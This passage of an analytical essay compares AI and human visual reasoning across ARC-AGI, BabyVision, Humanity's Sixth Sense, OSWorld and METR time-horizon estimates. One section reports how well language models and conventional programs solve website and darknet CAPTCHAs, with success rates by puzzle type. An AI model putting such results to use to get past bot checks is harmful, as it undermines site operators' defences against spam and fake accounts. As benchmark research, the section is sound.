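### The ARC-AGI series

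In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, not by how many it already has. His ARC-AGI puzzles require little knowledge beyond what young children have about objects, space and number. They are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, and Chollet has argued that AI will have reached general intelligence when nobody can invent such tasks any more. The series is therefore a long-running test of the open-class claim, at least for one style of puzzle.

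In the first two versions of ARC-AGI, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. For example, if every area enclosed by a blue line becomes yellow in three pairs, the solver has to colour the enclosed areas of the new grid yellow. Puzzles in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, often combine several rules.

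ARC-AGI-1 stayed hard for AI for about five years. The winner of a public contest in 2020 solved about 20% of the puzzles. OpenAI announced results for its o3 model in December 2024, and *The Jumping Reasoning Curve* (Toh, Chia and colleagues, 2025) describes o3 as having outperformed people. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gives the model's scores as 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2.

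Papers can repeat comparisons between AI and people after they are out of date. *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) cites an average human score of 64.2% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and calls it far higher than the best AI methods could achieve, but the paper came out more than a year after o3's results.

On ARC-AGI-2, people solved 60% of the puzzles on average, and every puzzle was solved by at least two people. Both can be true without anyone getting a perfect score. If ten people each have a 60% chance of solving a puzzle, at least two of them will solve it 99.8% of the time. Astra's 95.0% is far above the average person's score, but a group of people could still solve puzzles that Astra missed.

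### ARC-AGI-3 and symbolic rules

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, explains how the foundation set the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3's video games. About 500 members of the public played the games. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among those who completed it, so it excludes people who gave up.

Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

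The games are the same in the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, so the difference between the scores comes mostly from memory rather than vision. The effect of reasoning effort fits this explanation. In the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the effort setting. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning turned off.

ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer moves than AI even after AI could complete the games. About six months later, Astra, using the Provider Adapter, needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

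In its notes, Astra turned each game into compact symbols, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player is carrying nothing. Other notes listed the lengths of moving parts and the order in which Astra planned to change them. In a separate run where it could execute code, Astra wrote programs to plan routes and predict the guards' movements in one maze game.

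The use of symbols shouldn't by itself disqualify a method as visual reasoning, since a person who solves a maze by numbering its junctions is still solving a visual problem.

The form of the input matters more. Toh and colleagues point out that models usually receive ARC-AGI puzzles as text, with each coloured square turned into a symbol. The organisers' earlier runs of ARC-AGI-3 also used text grids. If Astra received the games as text, it had to reason about space but didn't have to recover shapes from pixels, the step where models fail on ropes and fabric patterns.

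Han and colleagues' experiment partly addresses this gap, since GPT-5.6 Sol also did well when it received the public games as flat pictures, though less well with three-dimensional versions. Success on ARC-AGI is therefore good evidence that models can reason about spatial relations when given them exactly, but weak evidence that they can work out those relations from a photograph.

Toh and colleagues compared the two kinds of puzzle during an earlier period of fast progress. They tested three OpenAI models on 2,000 puzzles with coloured shapes and numbers, presented as pictures. With open-ended answers, GPT-4-Turbo scored 38.6%, GPT-4o 46.8% and o1 66.3%. Scores rose a lot within a year, but less abruptly than on ARC-AGI. When the researchers gave o1 a correct description of the picture, it reasoned well, so its main weakness was perception. At that time, at least, models were improving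 faster on puzzles they received as text than on puzzles they received as pictures, which fits the lag claim.

### BabyVision after publication

BabyVision is a better test of seeing than ARC-AGI because models receive its puzzles as pictures and the average adult scores 94.1%. When Chen and colleagues published it in January 2026, the best model scored 49.7%. By November, a site that collects results from elsewhere listed 82.0% for the best model without tools and 95.4% for one that could write and run Python.

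These second-hand figures are less trustworthy than scores published with their measurement methods. The closest such score to 82.0% is Kimi-K3's 80.8%, which used the AllSpark Team's resizing and crops. That makes 82.0% plausible, but cropping is a form of tool use, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

If the Python figure is right, AI has effectively tied with people. The difference between 95.4% and 94.1% is five questions out of 388, which could easily be chance. A tie would refute a fixed-task claim about BabyVision that allowed code. Without tools, the best reported score is still 12 points below the adults' score.

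The rise might also come partly from training aimed at the test. BabyVision's 388 questions and answers may have entered the training data, in which case models could have memorised the answers without learning anything about vision. Or developers may have seen which puzzles their models failed and generated thousands of similar ones. If a model has practised on similar mazes and can now solve new ones, it has learned the task, and the fixed-task claim about that kind of maze is false.

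You can't tell from a high score whether a model solved the puzzles or memorised the answers. For example, a model that can solve 60% of the puzzles and has memorised the answers to 55% of the rest will score 60 + 0.55 × 40 = 82%.

Someone could test for memorisation by writing 388 new puzzles of the same types as BabyVision's. If the model scored 60% on these, memorisation would be the likely explanation for its earlier 82%, since chance would account for a drop of only about six points. If it scored 82% again, the improvement would be real for these types of puzzle. A third set, with types that BabyVision doesn't include, would show whether the improvement extended to other visual puzzles.

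Memorisation may not explain most of the rise, because resizing and cropping pictures produced large gains without any retraining. Much of the improvement was therefore available to anyone who changed how models receive pictures. But general training on generated pictures has had only small or moderate effects on BabyVision and its drawing version, so a developer who wanted a much higher score quickly would have good reason to train on the test's own types of puzzle.

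Companies can fit a model to a test without intending to. If they compare several versions of a model and release the one that does best on BabyVision, they will favour versions that happen to suit that test. A test influences more of these choices the longer it has been public.

### Newer models on new questions

Humanity's Sixth Sense avoids most of these problems. Guo and colleagues tested older and newer models on questions that came out in October 2026, after all the models had finished training.

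| Models, from oldest to newest | Scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 5, 5.5 | 23.5%, 30.5%, 44.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.0%, 31.2%, 46.6% |
| Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 Flash | 32.6%, 31.9%, 39.8%, 41.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.2, 1.3 | 24.5%, 37.4% |
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 | 34.5%, 40.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna | 21.6%, 21.0% |

Claude Opus gained 14.1 points from version 5 to 5.5, and Sol gained 15.4 from GPT-6 to GPT-6.1. Each score has a margin of error of about four points, so these gains are too large to be due to chance. Each newer model closed about a quarter of the gap between its predecessor and people.

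This is stronger evidence of progress than a rise on an old test. Developers couldn't have trained on the questions or used scores on them to choose between versions of a model. The same judge also scored the older and newer models on the same questions at about the same time. On an old test, the first and latest scores often come from different teams using different harnesses.

The newer models didn't improve by reasoning for longer, either. Opus 5.5 used about half as much reasoning text per question as Opus 5, and GPT-6.1 Sol used about 30% less than GPT-6 Sol.

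The gains came from several kinds of question. Opus 5.5 improved most on abstract questions, by 25.5 points, and least on physical ones, by 9.9. GPT-6.1 Sol showed nearly the opposite pattern, gaining 17.2 points on physical questions and 11.1 on abstract ones. Both models improved by more than 12 points on social questions. Opus 5.5 gained more than twice as much on still pictures as on video.

A remaining weakness is that the pictures and clips come from public websites, so models may have seen some of them in training, although not with these questions. Developers may also have trained newer models on similar questions about everyday scenes, which could have improved the models more at this style of question than at other kinds of visual inference.

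Progress was also uneven. In the table, eight of the ten newer models scored higher than their predecessor and two scored slightly lower. The average gain was about 6.5 points. Astra, the best model, trails people by 39.5 points, so closing the gap would take about six more average gains, or three as large as the ones Opus and Sol just made. This projection is very rough because the last questions are probably the hardest.

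### A bet with fixed terms

Most predictions about AI's limits are too vague to check, but in June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander made a specific one. He bet a reader that image generators would learn to combine objects and relations correctly within three years. At the time, OpenAI's new DALL-E 2 often put the right objects in the wrong places.

The terms listed five prompts. One asked for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth. On 1 June 2025, the best image generator would get ten tries at each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail.

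These terms are more generous to AI than they look. A generator that gets a picture right only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of getting it right at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.8¹⁰). At that rate, a bet on it would win about 99% of the time.

Alexander claimed victory after only three months, using pictures that a Google model had made from prompts with robots in place of the people. Readers objected that these were not the agreed prompts, and he withdrew the claim. In July 2025 he reported that GPT-4o had met the terms. Although the prompts were in writing, the two sides still had to settle what counted as a correct picture.

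The sceptical side lost the bet. The bet was about drawing pictures rather than interpreting them, so it bears only indirectly on visual reasoning. It is still a good model for a fixed-task claim because it specified the task, the date, the number of attempts and the score needed.

Fu and colleagues measured part of the improvement more systematically. They asked people to judge whether pictures matched 75 short prompts, each describing one relation between two things, such as a tiger chasing a rabbit. For simple relations like "on" and "near", people judged that over 80% of DALL-E 3's pictures matched, compared with under 40% of DALL-E 2's. DALL-E 3 did worse when the researchers reversed some of the prompts, so that a rabbit chased a tiger. It also had trouble with most prompts that combined two relations. So a generator could improve a great deal on the familiar version of a task and still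 fail on close variants.

### Weighing the record

Models have overtaken the average person on ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and the Bongard problems, and trained networks learned to solve the SVRT. Models have apparently also reached the human level on BabyVision and ARC-AGI-3 under the more generous conditions. Anyone who predicted when one of these tests launched that AI would never match people on it, with any tools or training, would probably have been wrong.

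However, the clearest cases are tests that people don't find easy. People averaged 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1, 60% on ARC-AGI-2 and 47 out of 99 on the Bongard problems, so a model could pass these tests and still fail at things nearly everyone can do. BabyVision is closer to what the claims are about, and the best reported score on it without tools is still below the human score.

"Vision language models are blind", a 2024 study, should be an even better case. It tested whether models could tell if two circles overlap, how often two lines cross and which letter in a word is circled. The researchers assumed that people would get everything right, and the best of four models was right about three quarters of the time. We would learn more about tasks that are easy for people by testing current models on newly drawn pictures than from another ARC-AGI score. Current models may do well, since they score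 near the maximum on several other early tests of basic vision.

The gaps also seem to be closing faster, from about eight years for the SVRT to five for ARC-AGI-1 and less than a year for the newest tests. Part of this apparent speedup arises because a recent test can have a closing time only if its gap closed quickly. Suppose half of all gaps take one year to close and half take ten. Among two-year-old tests, every gap that has closed will have taken one year, even if nothing has sped up. The gains on Humanity's Sixth Sense are better evidence of fast progress, because they don't depend on which gaps have already closed.

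Researchers keep finding gaps with new tests. Zhang and colleagues published ActiveVision six months after BabyVision, and Humanity's Sixth Sense followed in October. People scored far higher than the best model on both, which supports the open-class claim so far. But the size of these gaps is weak evidence about whether AI is catching up, because researchers rarely publish a test that models already pass. The effort needed to find a gap would be better evidence, but hardly anyone records it.

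The ARC-AGI tests began with single puzzles, then moved to harder puzzles and then to games. For the next version, ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether AI can improve itself. Neither is easy for ordinary adults. This may mean that test designers are running out of flat, abstract puzzles that people solve easily and AI doesn't. They can evidently still make such tests from realistic pictures of ropes, hedges and fabric.

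### Whether survivors get too little attention

A list of famous tests could make AI's progress look faster than it is. Companies have more reason to announce that a model has passed a well-known test than to mention one it still fails. OpenAI's announcement of Astra includes all three ARC-AGI tests but neither BabyVision nor the Bongard problems. Researchers also tend to move on to newer tests, so they can lose track of older tasks that models still fail.

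Some tasks can also stay hard while a test's average score rises. On BabyVision, for example, resizing and cropping images helped much less with following lines than with the other puzzles. If a later model solved everything except the line puzzles, which make up 83 of the 388 questions, it would score 79%, and someone who saw only that score might conclude that the test was nearly solved.

But a gap can also look more durable than it is because nobody has retested it. The latest SVRT result with only a few examples and o1's score of 43 on the Bongard problems both come from models that are now two or more generations old. In such cases, "not reached" may only mean that nobody has tested newer models. Wüst and colleagues found ten Bongard problems that no model they tested solved in any version of the task. They recommended these problems for further research, and testing a current model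 on them would take very little work.

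## Visual tasks outside the laboratory

Researchers choose the tasks in most tests, often because models fail them. Two practical uses of vision provide a different kind of evidence. Website owners have long used visual puzzles to block automated programs, and companies now sell AI agents that operate ordinary software by looking at the screen.

### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a short puzzle that a visitor must solve before a website lets them register, post or buy something. It works only if it is easy for people and hard for programs, so website owners have relied on something like the open-class claim for over twenty years. They have a stronger motive than researchers to find such tasks, because a puzzle that programs can solve lets in spam and fake accounts.

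Early CAPTCHAs showed distorted text, which no longer separates people from programs. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), people got 50–85% of the puzzles right, while programs got 85–100% and were faster on almost every kind. The low human scores may partly reflect strict marking, since some of the lowest came from distorted text where answers had to match the capitalization.

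CAPTCHAs that rely on recognising objects no longer stop AI models either. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle that asked for a particular animal. Puzzles that require exact positions have stayed effective for longer. *COGNITION* (2025) tested seven models on 18 kinds of CAPTCHA from real websites. The models reliably solved those that depend on recognition, but did much worse when they had to locate something precisely, reason through several spatial steps or compare frames.

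Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, built ten kinds of CAPTCHA and had models solve them by clicking and dragging. These are the success rates of the three best models on five of the ten kinds:

| Puzzle | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing out text | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Choosing pictures by category | 98% | 73% | 98% |
| Sliding a piece into line | 98% | 92% | 69% |
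| Putting tiles back in order | 97% | 54% | 37% |
| Clicking icons in a given order | 56% | 28% | 25% |
| Average of all ten kinds | 90% | 74% | 70% |

Success rates fell when the software also checked whether the clicks and drags looked like a genuine attempt. Many real websites now rely on behavioural signals such as mouse movements and click timing.

One reason for the change is that harder puzzles also keep people out. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 people using Google's reCAPTCHA v2, notes that CAPTCHAs have become harder for people as well as for programs, and concludes that websites should stop using this technology. In the other 2023 study, behavioural checks were the quickest kind for people to complete.

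A visual puzzle can also stop keeping bots out long before AI sees as well as people do. A program that solves a puzzle only 20% of the time needs five attempts on average, which is easy to manage unless the site limits retries. Some services also pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, so bots can get past even a puzzle that no program can solve. The move to behavioural signals therefore shows that the gap in visual ability between AI and people became too small to protect websites, but AI could still be far behind people on many of these puzzles.

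Designers can still find visual tasks that models fail. In *COGNITION*, changing puzzles to require exact locations and some implicit counting cut the best models' success rate from over 95% to zero. This supports the open-class claim if ordinary visitors still find the changed puzzles easy.

Training can make CAPTCHAs obsolete. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) describes a model trained on seven kinds of generated puzzles. Its success rate on new generated puzzles rose from about 30% to over 80%. As in the other training experiments, the improvement carried over unevenly when the model was tested on other puzzles, which here were 26 real-world variants.

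### Hard for AI, or hard for a general-purpose model

Some websites cannot use behavioural signals because their visitors switch off JavaScript, the code that runs in a browser. The visitors do this because JavaScript can be used to track them, according to Help Net Security's *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer*. These websites have to rely on the puzzle alone to tell people from bots.

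Fehrensen and Hubler (2026), in *Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM*, tested three kinds of puzzle from such sites. In one, the middle of a picture is out of line with the rest, and the visitor has to turn it back into place. The two researchers, at Bern University of Applied Sciences, compared general-purpose models with conventional image-processing programs based on methods that are decades old. The table gives the number of correct answers out of ten:

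| Puzzle | Conventional program | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.20 with reasoning | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the middle of a picture into line | 10 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Click the ring that has a gap | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Choose the squares that contain insects | Not applicable | 10 | 9 | 8 |

On the rotation puzzle, the program took 0.006 seconds and Gemini took 67 seconds. Grok and GPT-4o got about one in ten right, roughly what they would get by guessing among the eight possible answers.

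The program's lead over Gemini could be luck, because the study used only ten puzzles. Their results differed on three, all in the program's favour, which would happen one time in eight (0.5³) if the two were equally reliable. The study also had no human participants, and its models were not the newest. Fehrensen and Hubler used GPT-4o, from 2024, because they could not control how random the answers were in OpenAI's later models. So the study is weak evidence about whether people still have an advantage over the best models.

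The rotation puzzle is good evidence that "hard for AI" is ambiguous. The puzzle requires one exact measurement, and a program written for it can make that measurement almost instantly but can't find an insect. Gemini found every insect in photographs, drawings and pixel art, but was unreliable at the rotation. The claim that this puzzle is harder for AI than for people is therefore false if "AI" means any computer program, but at least plausible for the models in the study if it means a general-purpose model. People who say that a visual task is hard for AI usually mean a general-purpose model, because the interesting comparison is with a person, who can do many different tasks without new software for each.

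Specialised software doesn't always match people either. On microscope images of tissue and cells, Rasheed and colleagues report scores of 23.8 for GPT-6 Astra, 57.1 for the specialised model and 82.0 for people. Reading these images requires expertise, so the task isn't easy for people, but the results show that a task can be hard for both kinds of AI.

A model that can call a specialised program should in principle combine the strengths of both. When Fehrensen and Hubler supplied the program's answers to the rotation puzzles, GPT-4o and Grok used them and got all ten right. Gemini replaced some of the program's answers with its own and got eight right. In one puzzle where it did this, the website's picture was slightly crooked, which made the correct answer look a little wrong. Gemini's answer was off by 180 degrees.

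Some tasks, such as the ring puzzle, require a model's output to be exact. Grok, with its reasoning turned off, correctly described the open ring as the cyan one in the lower centre of the picture, but the coordinates it gave were too far from it to count as a click. Operating a computer also requires clicking the right spot.

### How an agent uses a screen

A computer-use agent works in a loop. Its harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model. The model writes an action, such as text to type or the coordinates of a click. The harness carries it out and takes another screenshot.

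An agent operating a computer sees the screen as a series of still pictures. In one task from OSWorld 2.0, a test of long office tasks, a pop-up drifts across a hotel booking page. The model can find the close button in the screenshot, but the pop-up has moved by the time the harness clicks. Agents fail at this task, which people find easy, but a shorter delay between screenshot and click might fix the problem without any improvement in the model's vision.

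Models are getting better at finding things on a screen. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate a named item in a screenshot, OpenAI reports 92.7% for Astra and 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

An agent can often avoid the screen by writing code. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the original OSWorld, a set of 361 short tasks on a Linux computer. About 15% of them require only typed commands, and a script can replace much of the clicking in another 30%. For example, one task is to fill the blank cells of a spreadsheet with the values above them, which takes a few lines of Python. A high score may therefore reflect coding ability as much as visual ability.

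### What the OSWorld scores mean

College students completed 72% of the original OSWorld tasks, typically in about two minutes each. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 83.5% on a corrected version. But the developers changed most of the instructions between the two tests, and Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. Flaws in the test probably caused some of the students' failures, so a fair comparison would need new human scores on the current version.

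The newer test, *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026), is harder and much longer. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, an agent submitting an expense claim has to read the rules, match receipts to bank charges and respond to an email that arrives while it is working. About 90% of the tasks came from trained annotators, who drew on tutorials, online discussions and their own work. They wanted difficult tasks, but not specifically ones that models misread.

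Each task has an average of 27 checkpoints, such as whether the claim contains the right amount. The full completion score is the share of tasks on which the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 equally weighted checkpoints, its partial score would be 95%, but it would fully complete only 25% of the tasks (0.95²⁷).

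The best agent in the June 2026 paper completed 20.6% of the tasks. In its September announcement of Astra, OpenAI reported a score of 72.6%. The two numbers are not comparable because OpenAI's is a partial score from a later version of the test and covers only tasks that work without the internet.

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Yuan and colleagues |
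| Claude Opus 5, two entries | 31.4% and 44.3% | 68.3% and 77.7% | Snorkel AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | OpenAI |

The middle row comes from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which helped develop the test. The leaderboard lists Opus 5 twice with the same settings, perhaps because the entries used different versions of the test. Agents there with partial scores between 68% and 73% completed 31–39% of the tasks. If Astra follows the same pattern, it completes about a third.

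Companies also choose how their reported scores are produced. According to notes on Steel.dev, a site that collects results, Google reported the best of three runs for Gemini 4 Argon, and Anthropic changed some of the tasks and grading for Claude Fable 5.1. These choices may be reasonable, but they mean that small differences between companies' scores don't show which model is better.

The main published figure for people on OSWorld 2.0 is how long they take. Two annotators completed each task to check that it was possible, but this doesn't show how often an ordinary office worker would pass all 27 checkpoints on the first try. Many people would probably miss at least one. A full-completion score of 20.6% therefore can't be compared with an assumed human score of 100%.

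Yuan and colleagues found that agents mainly lost track of requirements, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work, so most of their failures weren't about vision either. Forty-five tasks were tagged as requiring visual or spatial precision, such as rebuilding a part from an engineering drawing. GPT-5.5's partial score was slightly higher on these tasks than on the whole test (51.2% against 49.5%), while Claude Opus 4.7's was somewhat lower (43.9% against about 49%).

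This comparison can't isolate vision, because agents can avoid relying on it here too. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to other software. In about a third of their attempts, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the interface a user would see. Some harnesses encourage this. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes one that gives the agent a command line as well as a mouse and keyboard.

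OSWorld 2.0 therefore reveals less about vision itself than the tests of ropes and fabric patterns do. But it better shows how often poor vision matters in office work. For the agents tested in June, poor vision seems to have mattered less than forgetting and carelessness.

### Whether computer use trails software

The lag claim, that vision will keep trailing AI's abilities in text and code, requires a measure that works across different kinds of task. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses the length of tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve:

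p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes people, h is the horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two minutes and β is 0.6, a typical value for software tasks, the model succeeds 50% of the time on a two-minute task and 23% of the time on an eight-minute task, where log₂(h / t) is −2.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons on nine existing tests. The best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics and science questions. Their horizons in computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, or roughly two minutes.

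Computer use therefore had a much shorter horizon than the others, though it was doubling about as fast. METR put the delay at about two years. That fits the other figures, since a factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, which take just under two years at four months each. If the horizons kept growing at the same rate, computer use would stay about two years behind.

That may not support the lag claim, because the cause may not be vision. In WebArena, one of METR's two computer-use tests, agents received web pages as structured text, yet their horizon was about as short as on the original OSWorld, where they received pictures. Of the OSWorld failures that the test's developers examined, 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks. Inaccurate clicks can't explain the WebArena result, so agents must also have had trouble with something else, such as planning a series of actions.

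The estimates are also rough. For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores, so it assumed that success fell with task length as it does on software tasks. METR warns that the result for any single test is noisy.

METR's later updates focus on software. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with a new set of tasks and got the same long-run doubling time, 196 days. In September 2026, METR still said on its regularly updated page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that other domains had similar trends at different levels.

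OSWorld 2.0 allows a crude update for computer use. If every task is treated as 1.6 hours long, Opus 5's full-completion scores imply a horizon of about 40 to 75 minutes under METR's formula with the same β of 0.6. Growing from two minutes to that range in about a year and a half takes four to five doublings, or one roughly every four months. That is within the two to six months that METR found for software and reasoning in 2025. By this estimate, the horizon for computer use kept growing quickly, but there is no sign that it grew faster than the horizon for software and caught up.

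However, task length may be a poor guide to difficulty here. Yuan and colleagues found that only 11% of the tasks that take people less than half an hour were easy for agents, while 44% were hard. These percentages are imprecise because they are consistent with a group of only 9, 18 or 27 tasks. Still, they suggest that a single time horizon doesn't capture short tasks that agents fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as the drifting pop-up.

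Computer use has trailed software, but these results don't show how much of the delay comes from vision. Researchers could find out by giving the same agents the same office tasks twice, once as screenshots and once as complete text descriptions, with code blocked both times.
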